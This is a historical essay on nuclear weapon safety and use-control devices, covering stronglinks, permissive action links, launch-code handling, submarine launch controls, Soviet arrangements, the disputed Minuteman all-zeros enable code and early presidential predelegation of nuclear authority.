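*The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, by the Sandia engineers Plummer and Greenwood (1998), explains the principle. Designers place the parts needed for a detonation behind a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. The barrier needs one opening so that the weapon can work, and a rugged mechanical switch called a stronglink closes it. The stronglink moves only when it receives the right pattern of pulses, often 24, each of which is one of two types. A weapon generally has two stronglinks of different design, so that one kind of damage is unlikely to defeat both. Other parts, called weaklinks, fail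 at fairly low levels of heat or stress. In a fire, a weaklink should fail and disable the weapon before the barrier or the stronglink gives way.

Twenty-four pulses of two types can form 2^24, or about 16.8 million, patterns. If each pulse produced by an accident were as random as a coin toss, the chance of a match would be 1 in 16.8 million. But a damaged wire may send a long run of identical pulses or a regular alternation, so those patterns are much more likely than that. The engineers therefore analyze each pattern to make sure that no natural source is likely to generate it. They aim for a chance of an accidental match far below one in a million. Donnell calls this property incompatibility, meaning that nothing will duplicate the energy or information by accident.

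The pattern does not need to be secret, because disclosing it would not make lightning any more likely to reproduce it. The designers can publish it, discuss it with colleagues and build it permanently into the device.

Stronglinks and permissive action links also handle errors differently. Most stronglinks lock after a single wrong pulse, and further pulses neither advance the mechanism nor return it to the start. An accident might send stray pulses for minutes, and if the device allowed repeated tries, those pulses would have many chances to match the unique signal. A permissive action link can allow a few mistakes because people enter its code and sometimes mistype it. Bellovin notes that safety engineers rejected the keyboard as an input device for the unique signal.

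Sandia insisted on separate hardware and separate groups of engineers for safety and use control. Stevens gives timing as a reason. A safety switch should close as late as possible, after the decision to attack has become irrevocable, while a use-control switch should close soon after a valid authorization arrives, so that the weapon is ready. A single switch for both would have to close either too early for safety or too late for readiness.

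In practice, the division was not always so neat. One version of the B61 bomb was the first weapon with the new safety hardware, but the Air Force carried it on ageing F-4 aircraft that could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send the signal on the ground when it entered the code for the permissive action link. The Air Force instead kept that safety device disabled while the aircraft stood on alert. This left the use-control lock in place but removed one of the bomb's two protections against accidental detonation.

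After a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966, the Livermore laboratory suggested a mechanical feature that would have served both safety and use control. Jack Howard of Sandia wrote to the physicist Edward Teller, who led an Air Force committee on the accident, and urged careful thought before the government abandoned its policy of keeping the two functions separate.

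### The one path that matters

Bellovin studied permissive action links because he hoped to find a lesson for computer security, where people regularly get around locks without opening them. The lesson he drew was to "find the One True Mandatory Path — and block it."

A designer can look for a step that every detonation must go through, whoever starts it and by whatever means, and put one very good lock there. If the designer instead put a lock on each part of the weapon, every lock would need its own protection, and a single overlooked route to detonation would make them all worthless. Wiesner's interim measure for some bombs, a combination lock over the arming-plug socket, was a simple version of the single lock.

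Blocking a single path also lets the designer analyze the blocking component by itself, because its protection does not depend on the rest of the weapon behaving correctly. Computer scientists use the term "trusted computing base" for the parts of a system that must work if the system is to be secure, and they try to keep it small enough to check. If the designer is mistaken about the mandatory path, however, someone could bypass the lock by using another path. Bellovin acknowledges this limit by telling engineers to understand exactly what problem they are solving.

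He adds another requirement, that the vital secret should not be inside the module. A device that compares an entered code with a stored one cannot fully meet this requirement, because it has to store the code somewhere. The device could instead use the code as a decryption key and store its instructions only in encrypted form, so a captor without the key would lack essential information. Bellovin considers this possibility for the later locks, along with the simpler one that a small computer controls a set of switches. He found no published evidence that any lock uses encrypted instructions.

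Much of Bellovin's analysis is inference. He worked largely from the open literature on safety devices and assumed that the secret use-control devices resemble them. Stevens, writing from inside the program, confirms that both kinds of device are normally open switches in the arming circuits. But Bellovin also thought it likely that permissive action links control one of the stronglinks, and Stevens contradicts this, reporting that Sandia did not let safety and use control share hardware functions. Bellovin ended his talk by admitting that he still knew nothing definite about how the locks work. His rule about the mandatory path is sound engineering even if no lock works the way he guessed.

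### The claim about public-key cryptography

In 1976, researchers at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, the two-key method behind digital signatures. Some people in the field believe the NSA had discovered it a decade earlier because of the locks on nuclear weapons.

The claim that Kennedy's 1962 order on the locks was the basis for the NSA's invention of public-key cryptography goes back to a 1993 colloquium for Gustavus Simmons, a Sandia cryptographer who had led the blackhat team in the 1960s. In Bellovin's account, which Peterson (2013) reports in *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the retired NSA cryptographer Jim Frazer made the claim to the audience, and Simmons nodded in vigorous agreement. Bellovin had already described the scene in nearly the same words in a December 1997 message, which Karn (1997) quotes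 in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, also claimed that the agency had the idea ten years before Stanford, but he offered no proof.

Frazer was in a position to know. Simmons's nod is weaker support, because a few minutes earlier he had told the same audience that he learned of public-key cryptography from a column in *Scientific American*. He probably had no firsthand knowledge of whether the NSA invented it in the 1960s, though he may have learned the history afterwards.

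Bellovin's colleague Matt Blaze asked the Kennedy Library for the order and Wiesner's memorandum. The library released them with passages removed, and the remaining text did not mention public-key cryptography. Bellovin then noticed a sentence between two of the gaps, in which Wiesner wrote that the equipment "would certainly deter unauthorized use by military forces" during high tension or combat. Bellovin drew attention to the word "deter", reasoning that a lock prevents unauthorized use, while a record of who gave the order deters it because the guilty person expects to be identified. A digital signature provides such a record, so he inferred that the need to identify whoever ordered the use of a weapon led the NSA to invent digital signatures.

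The memorandum supports a simpler reading of "deter." In the sentence containing the word, Wiesner describes how well the proposed equipment would meet two of his four aims, protection against a deranged individual and control over forces in a crisis, in almost the same words he had used to list them. In the next surviving sentence of the White House copy, he turns to a third aim, the legal requirements of American control. The equipment consisted of coded switches and combination locks, which cannot produce signatures. Soldiers who know that they cannot open a lock may also be less inclined to try, which is deterrence in the ordinary sense. The missing passages could still prove Bellovin right, but the word alone is weak evidence.

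Bellovin also suggests a more practical reason to use public-key cryptography, which is to protect the secret code when it is sent to each lock. NSA practice is strongly against sending keys unprotected. If a lock published one key and kept the other secret, anyone could send it a code that only the lock could read. This explanation does not depend on one word in a censored memorandum, but Bellovin found no document to support it.

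Bellovin found no sign that the locks use public-key cryptography, and no need for them to. No known public-key system is secure with keys of six or twelve digits. Engineers built a prototype lock with public-key cryptography in the late 1980s, but the United States did not deploy it. If the 1962 order did lead to the invention of public-key cryptography, it more likely belonged in the system that carries orders and codes to the weapons.

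## How the codes are held, sent and changed

For a coded lock to be useful in wartime, someone has to generate its code, set it in the weapon, and keep a copy where headquarters can find it. Headquarters then has to send the code to the crew, and someone has to replace it afterwards. The code on the president's card doesn't go through these steps because it doesn't unlock any weapon.

### The president's card

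The president's card, which officials call the "biscuit", is reportedly a piece of plastic about the size of an index card (Knight-Boyle, *All the King's Weapons*, 2025). It bears a random code that a machine at the National Security Agency generates daily. According to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020), a duty officer in the Pentagon's command center reads out a sequence of letters, and the president gives the matching response from the card. Officers take a correct response as proof that they are talking to the president, or to the next survivor in the chain of command.

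Presidents have lost the card. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI later found it in the hospital's trash. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months. The card does not unlock weapons, so a finder would have gained only a way to impersonate the president, and would still have had to get onto a secure line with officers who were expecting the president. The greater danger was that the president could not have proved who he was.

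The Clinton story is hard to reconcile with daily code changes, because his staff should have noticed the loss when they came to replace the card. Perhaps the agency generates codes daily but aides change the card less often, though published accounts do not settle this.

### Where the codes wait

Launch crews keep their own authentication code on a sealed card in a locked safe. On submarines, according to an article by retired Navy captain Mel Lyman for the Naval Submarine League, two people together control the safe, and the code in the order must match the sealed one exactly.

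Missile crews do not keep the enable codes for their missiles. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) reports that only the Pentagon's war room and the alternate command centers, such as Strategic Command in Nebraska, hold the codes that go into a launch order. The arrangement for bombs seems to differ. Bellovin reports that air bases store the codes for permissive action links in encrypted form, and suggests that the order could contain the key to decrypt them. If so, a base could store a long list of codes that nobody there could read, and headquarters would have to send only one short key.

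Storing readable codes at a base favours "always", because the base could still act on an order from a commander with advance authority if an attack destroyed headquarters. But a thief or a disobedient crew could take the codes from the base's safe, so holding them only at headquarters favours "never".

Storing a code at more sites makes it less likely to be lost but more likely to leak. Suppose, as an invented example, that each site has a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack and a 1 percent chance of leaking the code in a given year, and that the sites fail independently. If *n* sites each hold the whole code, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.5^*n*, and the chance that at least one leaks in a year is 1 − 0.99^*n*. Cryptographers can also divide a code into shares so that any two shares reveal it and one alone reveals nothing. Bellovin mentions such shared-control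 schemes without saying whether the United States uses them.

| Arrangement | Chance that the code survives the attack | Chance that the code leaks in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One site holds the whole code | 50% | 1% |
| Five sites each hold the whole code | 97% | 4.9% |
| Ten sites each hold the whole code | 99.9% | 9.6% |
| Five sites hold one share each, and any two shares are enough | 81% | 0.1% |

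Going from five full copies of the code to ten raises the chance that the code survives an attack by about 3 percentage points and nearly doubles the chance of a leak. Dividing the code among five sites makes it more likely to survive and less likely to leak than keeping it at a single site, but less likely to survive than keeping five full copies. It also requires two surviving sites to communicate with each other, or with the crew, during a nuclear war.

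A safe that holds launch codes may fail to open when they are needed. In *Russian Nuclear Launch Code Backup Procedure*, the security writer Schneier (2012) repeats a story from 1980 in which inspectors asked the Soviet general Georgy Novikov what he would do if a launch order came and the safe would not open. He said he would knock off the lock with a sledgehammer he kept nearby. The inspectors criticized him severely, but the head of the General Staff said he would be acting correctly. Such a safe can keep the codes from a passer-by but gives them little protection from the people who work beside it.

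### From the order to the keys

Once the president has chosen an attack and proved his identity, the Pentagon's command center turns the choice into a short coded order, the Emergency Action Message. Knight-Boyle says this takes one minute, and Blair says a couple of minutes. The message goes out over several channels at once to the missile, submarine and bomber crews.

If the authentication codes match, Blair writes, the crews assume that the order came from the president, although every code in it came from a command center. A few officers at the Pentagon verify the president's identity, but the crews receive nothing from the president's own card and check only that the order came from the Pentagon. An impostor who obtained the command center's codes could therefore deceive every crew without the card.

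The crews of intercontinental missiles then enter the number of the strike plan and the enable code and, at the set time, turn their keys. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. When both officers in a crew turn their keys, the crew casts one "vote", and two votes launch the missiles. Knight-Boyle points out that the launch would go ahead even if six officers refused, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. But four refusals would stop the launch if each came from a different crew, because a vote takes both officers. Since two votes are enough, the squadron can still launch if it loses three launch centers to an enemy attack or if three crews are disloyal or unwilling.

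Missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrived, and once launched they could not be recalled or disarmed. If the launch centers were out of action, the E-6B airborne command post could launch the missiles.

Messages have to be short partly because some radio links are slow. Bellovin thought the orders could carry digital signatures, but he noted that the extremely low frequency radio then used to reach submerged submarines sent about one bit a minute. A compact modern signature is 512 bits long, so it would have taken more than eight hours to send.

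Recent accounts agree on this outline but differ on important details. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which carries it out. Blair says the Pentagon sends it directly to the crews, and that Strategic Command, which receives it at the same time, could do almost nothing to stop it. Knight-Boyle says the briefcase that accompanies the president contains secure communications equipment, while Blair says it contains only war plans. Much of this information comes from interviews and press reports.

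They also disagree about warheads. Knight-Boyle says the order includes codes for both missiles and warheads. Blair and colleagues say that technicians unlock the permissive action links in missile warheads before mounting them on the missiles. On that account, the lock protects the warhead in storage and transit, but once the warhead is in a silo or submarine, only the launch-enable system keeps the crew from launching. Philippe, a co-author, had worked as a safety and security engineer on strategic nuclear weapons, but the article cites no document for the claim that the warheads are unlocked before mounting.

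The equipment that carries the orders is also changing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and reports that the Pentagon is replacing many of them. Congress has ordered yearly assessments of how well the systems would withstand a cyberattack. In the defense act for fiscal 2025, it also stated a policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities", but it left the method of validation to the Pentagon.

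### Changing a code after use

An enable code stays valid after the attack for which the president released it. Blair and colleagues examine the consequences for a limited nuclear war. A president who orders a small strike can release a selective code that lets crews fire particular missiles at particular targets. But a missile may fail or a new target may appear, and the president may be about to board a helicopter with poor communications. He therefore has reason to include further codes for backup strikes in the same message, or even a universal code that unlocks every missile.

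Commanders and crews would then be able to launch strikes that the president had not ordered. A president who wanted to stop the war could order them to hold fire, but he could not take the code back. To restore the lock, the National Security Agency would have to issue new codes, and couriers would have to carry them, with associated equipment, to every missile base and submarine. Changing the codes at a missile base often takes a full day. Submarines might need days or weeks just to return to port.

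Blair and colleagues conclude that the United States should rely less on limited nuclear strikes. They offer no evidence that any president has planned to release the universal code, and a president who feared this outcome could send only selective codes. Even with a universal code, a crew would need enough officers willing to act without an order. Their figures for recoding matter more than their scenario, because the recoding delay applies to any enable code that has leaked, in war or in peace.

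### The Code Management System

In peacetime, too, custodians change the codes in permissive action links, and each change gives someone a chance to see the new code. By the mid-1990s, the equipment for this work had built up over 30 to 40 years, with different boxes for different weapons and users, and was hard to maintain. Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* describes the replacement, the Code Management System, which entered use in the early 2000s for American weapons in Europe.

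Work on the system had begun in 1995. It consisted of nine software products and five pieces of hardware, and the field equipment fitted into a kit the size of a small suitcase. Custodians could use the system to recode, lock and unlock weapons, check their status and keep track of their codes. Its central part was a cryptographic processor that looked like a large metal laptop. Sandia and the factory in Kansas City supplied enough equipment for fifty kits, and the team planned to replace the remaining equipment for all American users by the end of 2003 or early 2004.

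End-to-end encryption improved security the most. Sandia does not publish its protocol, but the general principle is that the headquarters issuing a new code encrypts it with a key that matches one inside the weapon. The courier, the field kit and the technicians handle only the encrypted code, and the weapon decrypts it behind its own protective barriers. Sandia's engineers described the result as recoding in which the lock's data "are never exposed". A technician can change a code without learning it, and someone who steals the suitcase does not find the unencrypted codes in it.

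This kind of encryption protects a code only in transit. Headquarters still has to guard its copy, and someone still has to install the first key in each weapon. The weapon also needs circuits that can decrypt, so engineers had to modify the B61 bomb before the system could recode it this way. The software ran to about 160,000 lines, far too many for anyone to check with complete confidence. However, a fault in a part that handles only encrypted data may delay a recoding without revealing the code.

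### Submarines before and after 1997

For more than three decades, the crews of American ballistic-missile submarines could launch without an enable code from outside. They still had to receive a properly formatted message, decode it and match its sealed authentication value. According to Lyman, the message also had to make sense in the context in which it arrived, which no code can check. The captain then announced the release of nuclear weapons over the ship's loudspeakers, and the executive officer repeated the announcement over a separate telephone circuit. The weapons crew had to hear both before it acted.

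The Navy argued for years that a lock would be redundant because a launch took so many people. The two announcements, by the captain and the executive officer, did make it harder for one officer to act alone. But fewer people check the order than take part in the launch. A technician who hears the two officers agree cannot examine the message himself, so a conspiracy would have needed only the few who handled the message, provided the others obeyed.

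In 1992 a commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, reviewed these arrangements and recommended locking up a critical component on each submarine. The Navy chose the captain's key, which is needed for a launch, and moved it to a new safe. The crew does not know the combination and has to work it out from a value in the launch order. The Navy installed the safes in the summer of 1997, and the system took full effect on 1 October. Lyman insists that this is a launch-enable system, not a permissive action link, because it locks neither the warheads nor the individual launchers.

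The Navy wanted to protect readiness, so the new control had to work without lengthening the order, delaying the launch or making the missiles less reliable. The safe therefore has two locks with the same combination, and opening either one opens the safe. If each lock had a one in 1,000 chance of jamming, and the faults were independent, the chance of both jamming would be one in a million. The second lock also gives a burglar another way in, but the added risk seems small.

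A team on shore sets the combination, and each half of the team knows only half of it. Separate organizations create the combination and the sealed authentication value and distribute them by separate routes. The two come together only at the highest command centers. Lyman gives this separation as a main reason for the change, because a captain who finds that both are right has two independent signs that the order is real. He says the commission dismissed the danger of a rogue crew as fallacious. The safe still restrains a rogue crew, at least until someone cuts it open, but the details of how well it resists are secret.

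Officers still have room for judgment. Blair writes that if an order arrived without any earlier rise in alert level, the submarine crews would surface to confirm it. Lewis and Tertrais mention a captain who said that in peacetime he would insist on confirmation and a justification.

### British and Soviet reliance on people

Britain bought the Trident II missile from the United States but did not get the new safe with it. Lyman explains that the control had to be a purely American program and could not affect equipment that the two navies shared. The record on earlier British weapons is thin. Schneier mentions that bicycle locks once protected them but does not name the weapons or the years. Such a lock needs no code from outside, so whoever held the key could open it. Lewis and Tertrais place Britain among the parliamentary states, where the prime minister may have the legal authority but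 colleagues are expected to share in the decision.

The Soviet Union also began without locks on its nuclear weapons. At first, according to Podvig (2025), an order to use them carried authorization codes, which units compared with codes the General Staff had distributed in advance. Devices that physically blocked the weapons came much later. Bellovin reports that when the United States offered its lock technology in 1971, the Soviets declined, saying they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". An armed forces officer, a KGB security service officer and a political officer shared control.

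This is a stronger form of the two-person rule than pairing two colleagues from the same unit, because each of the three answered to a different superior. A conspirator would have had to win over people whose careers depended on reporting one another. The arrangement also had no codes to lose or locks to jam. But the protection lasted only as long as the three institutions remained loyal to the government or at odds with each other.

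Soviet policy changed after the refusal of 1971. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 1991 that all Soviet long-range weapons, on land and at sea, had electronic locks that opened only with codes from the leadership. Parrish writes that most tactical weapons had electronic combination locks too. If the newspaper was right, Soviet missile submarines had such locks at least six years before American submarines did.

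It is less clear who held the Soviet codes. In August 1991, senior officials including the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev. Roald Sagdeyev, a former director of the Soviet space program, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the military chief of staff could launch by merging two sets of codes, which Gorbachev and Yazov held at the time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, however, Russia's General Staff has direct access to both the unlock and the authorization codes and can start a missile attack without political permission. Western specialists quoted in The Moscow Times took the coup as proof that whoever has the president's nuclear briefcase does not necessarily control the weapons.

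That September, Blair told the Los Angeles Times that three senior commanders had agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He found it "unsettling" that the crucial obstacle to using the weapons had been individual officers' opposition.

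## The dispute over the all-zeros Minuteman code

The crew of an American land-based missile now needs an enable code from headquarters before it can launch. In 2004 Bruce Blair, an analyst and former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the code was 00000000 and every crew knew it, so crews did not need to receive it from headquarters. The Air Force later denied this to Congress, and Blair answered with passages from Air Force manuals.

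### What Blair claimed

In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described a conversation a month earlier with Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Blair asked him what he had believed in the 1960s about the locks on the Minuteman force, which had grown to 1,000 missiles in his time. McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation and regarded them as essential to central control. Blair then told him that the locks had been installed but everyone knew the combination. "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," McNamara said, and he demanded to know who had authorized it.

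In Blair's account, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, quietly set the locks to zeros. It did so because it worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock that might block a wartime order. Crews following the launch checklist had to confirm that no other digit had been dialed in by mistake. The locks "were activated in 1977."

Blair could vouch for only part of this himself. According to a National Park Service biography, he served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, where he was responsible for ten Minuteman II missiles and was the backup for forty more. He had seen the panel in his own launch center in those years, but the first Minuteman missiles had entered service a decade earlier, and he left before the change of 1977. He does not say who at SAC decided on the zeros, or when, and he cites no order.

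McNamara's account also calls for caution, because only Blair reports the conversation and McNamara was speaking more than thirty-five years after he left office. In August 1963 the Department of Defense had still not decided whether to put permissive action links on Minuteman. But McNamara had sent the Secretary of the Air Force a memorandum on the missile's safety on 14 July 1961, according to the file index in Air Force Systems Command's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961). Twelve days later the Air Force gave a study group its terms of reference, and that September the group recommended a launch-enable system. McNamara may have been remembering this system. If so, he could have been right that he had it installed but mistaken about what it did.

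### The Air Force's denial

News outlets repeated Blair's claim in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) repeats the account of the reply in *Foreign Policy*, whose reporter had seen the correspondence. The military told the committee that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman intercontinental ballistic missile). In the version Blair quotes, the military also denies that the code was used to launch one.

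The wording leaves room to reconcile this apparent contradiction. No crew has fired a Minuteman at an enemy, so strictly speaking nobody has used any code for that purpose. The Air Force may also have meant that the zeros on the panel were not the code itself, a possibility the manuals do not rule out.

According to Blair, the Air Force also told Congress that during the 1970s and in later decades crews had to receive a code from outside, and it included a picture of the panel that required one. That was true of the last years of the 1970s. But he says the Air Force did not mention the point in dispute, which was that SAC had changed both the panel and the procedure in 1977.

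### Four pieces of evidence

Blair (2015) replied on 1 March 2015, quoting two technical manuals, their launch checklists and a declassified SAC history. He was a party to the dispute and chose the passages himself, but he gives page and paragraph numbers, so anyone who obtains the documents can check the quotations.

The first manual, in force in June 1973, describes a launch enable panel with eight thumbwheels, small numbered wheels that a crew member turns to set a digit. "Under normal conditions" the wheels were set to 00000000. This confirms Blair's memory of the panel but does not by itself establish that the zeros were the unlock code, because a crew might have had to dial in something else before a launch. The March 1978 manual uses the same phrase for a different setting, the characters P7 repeated six times. That was certainly not the unlock code, since the crew had to replace it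 with the real one.

The fifth step of the checklist in the 1973 manual told a crew member to move the switch on the panel to "enable." Blair found no step for entering a code, or any other reference to one. A crew that followed the checklist would have left the wheels at zero, turned the switch and enabled its missiles. Blair adds that he and thousands of other former crew members can attest that the wheels stayed at zero during the firing procedure.

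Because the manual was unclassified, a secret instruction could have supplied the missing step, but the 1978 checklist makes this unlikely. The checklist is also part of an unclassified manual, and it includes an instruction to insert the unlock code "in accordance with SAC directives", so SAC could mention the step in public without revealing the number. The instruction to double-check the zeros has less support, because it appears in none of the passages Blair quotes and so rests on his memory.

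The 1973 manual does not make clear which code the missile checked. When the crew member turned the switch, the panel made a "secure code for enable command" available to a second panel, which sent the command to the missiles. That code may have been eight zeros, or it may have been a different number stored in the equipment and released when the wheels were set to zeros. If it was a different number, the Air Force could be right that eight zeros was never the code, and Blair could also be right that crews would have fired with the panel set to zeros. In both cases, the crew could send the command without getting a number from anyone else.

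The manuals' designations show that the 1973 manual covers Minuteman II and the 1978 manual covers Minuteman III, so the new step could reflect a difference between the models rather than a change over time. The step's number, 16A, is weak evidence against this, because an editor would use such a number to add a step to an existing list without renumbering the rest. The Minuteman III manual dates from November 1975, and the quoted text comes from its fourteenth revision.

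SAC's official history for 1977 is the best evidence in the dispute. It covers a program called Rivet Save, which first required SAC to end each launch center's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code." SAC then had to install a new panel that could enable the missiles only after the crew received an unlock code in the launch order.

SAC could not have removed the code from the launch centers unless it had been there, so the history establishes that crews had the code in the room with them until Rivet Save, whatever its digits were. SAC's historians finished the volume in August 1978, long before the public argument, and had no obvious reason to invent a weakness in their own command's arrangements. In the passage Blair quotes, they do not give the digits or explain when and why SAC first put the code in the launch centers. No document yet supports Blair's account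 on those points, and his claim about SAC's motive is the least well supported part.

Blair also attacks the Air Force's general credibility. He quotes a 1962 manual, according to which a certain alarm meant that one more fault could start a countdown, and cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. These are reasons to doubt official assurances about safety, but they are not evidence of where SAC kept the enable code.

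### Why the code left the launch center

Rivet Save was a program to save money. In the early years of Minuteman, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*, crews worked tours of 36 to 40 hours, spending 8 to 12 hours at a time underground and resting in the building above between shifts. In July 1977 a single 24-hour shift replaced this pattern. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting*, a secondary account, reports that Rivet Save reduced the number of Minuteman crew members by a third. The Park Service's date independently supports Blair's. However, its biography of Blair describes him working 24-hour shifts several years earlier, so practice may have differed between bases.

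Fewer crews meant that each went on alert more often, and nobody could be expected to stay attentive underground for a whole day and night. The Air Force therefore decided to let one of the two officers sleep in the launch center. This conflicted with the two-person rule, because the officer still awake was in effect alone with the launch equipment and, under the old arrangement, the enable code. SAC responded by taking the code away from the crews.

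Blair writes that crews had been sleeping on duty all along and that the Air Force ignored it. If he is right, the two-person rule was weaker in practice than on paper for years, and the code in the launch center gave no protection in that period against the officer who was awake.

Blair's campaign may also have played a part. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, he urged it, first by letter and then through members of Congress, to consider what terrorists could do if they seized a launch center. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article on the terrorist threat that called for activating the locks. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) describes the official reaction to the article as apparently swift, and *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) credits Blair with getting real codes into use. But a program that replaced equipment in launch centers across several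 states in 1977 must have begun before an article published that year could have had any effect. Blair's earlier letters could have mattered, but his 2015 reply attributes the change to Rivet Save and does not mention the campaign.

### A lock on the launch equipment

In his 2004 column, Blair called the Minuteman locks permissive action links. Bellovin corrected him a few months later, explaining that the device was a launch-enable system because it controlled the missile's launch and was not part of the warhead. The mistake puzzled Bellovin, who respected Blair's work and had cited it.

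The correction means that someone who knew the all-zeros setting could not have used it to arm a warhead taken off its missile. It also means that SAC did not defy Kennedy's order of June 1962 by keeping the Minuteman code in the launch centers, because that order covered weapons for NATO, not Minuteman missiles in the American Midwest.

Bellovin also argued that permissive action links had nothing to do with American launch officers, because the links were meant to protect weapons that allies held or that an enemy might capture. This is too strong, since Wiesner's memorandum had listed unauthorized use by American forces among the dangers. But Bellovin is right that the Minuteman device had a different main purpose. In 2025 he described the coded switches on missiles based in the United States as a control on the officers in the launch centers. The switches were not meant to control senior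 officers, because those officers had access to the code numbers.

Popular versions of the story lost these distinctions and added details. Today I Found Out's *For Nearly Two Decades the Nuclear Launch Code at all Minuteman Silos* says that Kennedy ordered permissive action links for every nuclear device, and that SAC set the code to zeros on "all 50" missiles almost as soon as McNamara left office. Blair's column contains none of this. He puts the force at 1,000 missiles. The period that Congress asked about, 1962 to 1977, includes nearly all of McNamara's tenure and is fifteen years long, not nearly two decades.

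### The safeguards that remained

An officer who knew the enable code could not start a nuclear war alone. A launch normally took four officers, as it does today, with two in each of two launch centers. The keys in each center were too far apart for one person to reach both. The design that the 1961 study group examined let a single center order a launch in case its squadron had lost the other centers in an attack. That command would take effect only after six hours, and another center could suspend it before then.

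These safeguards all depended on people refusing to cooperate. According to Bellovin, they were also weaker than they appeared, because launch officers had worked out ways for one person to turn both keys.

The study group, chaired by James Fletcher, an engineer who later headed NASA, had doubts about relying on numbers of people. It thought the usual two were too few for a system that could launch 50 missiles at once. It also objected that engineers calculated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. This is correct only if the failures are independent, and people who live and work in the same conditions may not behave independently. The group pointed out that hijackings and attacks on police officers tend to come in spurts.

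An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose one officer in 1,000 would take part in an unauthorized launch. If four officers decide independently, the chance that all four would take part is (1/1,000)^4, or one in a trillion. Now suppose that once the first officer decides to take part, each of the others has a one in ten chance of going along, because they share the same fears and hear the same rumors. The chance becomes 1/1,000 × (1/10)^3, or one in a million, a million times greater. Nobody knows the real figures, and the group admitted it had no systematic data.

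An enable code held elsewhere does not have this weakness. Four officers who agree still lack the number, and so do forty.

### Whom the lock restrained

The lock was meant to restrain the people in the launch center, but they had the code. A random eight-digit code would have kept out almost any stranger who had to guess it, but the crew had no need to guess if the checklist led them through the procedure with the right setting already on the panel. A random code taped to the wall would have restrained them no more than the zeros did.

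The arrangement probably grew out of the original design. The Fletcher group wanted something that would keep every missile disabled until an enable order arrived over SAC's alert network. It considered posting officers in a hardened room beside each silo to throw the enabling switch by hand, but the Air Force objected that this would double the missile's operating cost over five years. The group settled for switches in the launch centers and listed as a remaining problem that the enable system was in the same room as the launch officer. The crew was supposed to wait for the order to enable, but only their obedience kept them from enabling the missiles without it.

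This suggests a less dramatic explanation than Blair's. Rather than sabotaging a working lock, SAC may have kept using equipment designed to give the crew control of the switch, and left the code wheels at zero because no procedure called for anything else. The evidence is not enough to choose between the two explanations, and SAC's interest in readiness is consistent with both.

The device still guarded against accidents. A missile that had not received an enable command would not launch on a false signal from a faulty circuit, whether or not the code was secret. Wilkes's safety switch became a control on people once it required a secret. The Minuteman device had the hardware for such control, but without a secret it worked only as a safety device.

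| Situation | Code kept in the launch center | Code sent with the launch order |
|---|---|---|
| A fault produces a false launch signal | The missile ignores it unless someone has enabled the missile | The same |
| Two crews decide to launch without an order | The lock does not stop them | The lock stops them unless they obtain the code |
| Intruders seize launch centers | The lock does not stop them if they know the procedure | The lock stops them unless they obtain the code |
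| A valid order arrives, but its enable code is missing or garbled | The crews can launch | The crews cannot launch |

The last row shows the drawback SAC accepted in 1977, which explains why a command devoted to readiness might have put off the change. The change has lasted. Air Force Global Strike Command, which now runs the missiles, describes a procedure in which the National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes and enabling the missile is a separate first step.

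If Blair reported him correctly, McNamara made an easy mistake. An inspector checking the locks would have seen a panel, a row of code wheels and a missile that would not launch until someone turned the enabling switch. The inspector would have discovered that the lock did not restrain the crew only by asking where the crew got the code. The Fletcher group came close to that question in September 1961, when it recommended studying whether to move the enabling function up to squadron or wing level. SAC removed the code from the launch centers in 1977 so that one of the officers could sleep.

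## Advance permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons

When Strategic Air Command (SAC) took the enable code out of its launch centers in 1977, it restrained the missile crews but not SAC's commander. From 1959, the general in that post and a few other senior commanders had written permission from the president to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to get a decision from Washington. The government kept the documents granting this permission secret for nearly forty years and still withholds parts of them.

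### Air defense

Until the United States had nuclear antiaircraft weapons, any use of an atomic weapon required the president's explicit permission. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of MIT, advised President Eisenhower that this would not work against bombers. Defenders would have too little time to get permission because they had to fire as soon as the warning system identified the bombers, while the bombers were still far from their targets. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), the panel asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". The panel saw little danger to people below, since all the air defense weapons together would have about the explosive power of one strategic weapon.

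In March 1956 the government's basic security policy left it to the president to decide on any advance authorization to use nuclear weapons (*NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, The President and the Bomb, 1956). Eisenhower signed the first such authorization on 18 April. It covered air attacks on the United States, its territories and the air defense zones off its coasts, according to a later analysis by James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council (Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*). Detailed procedures followed in December. On 1 January 1957 the Air Force declared operational the Genie, a nuclear rocket that fighters would fire at bombers.

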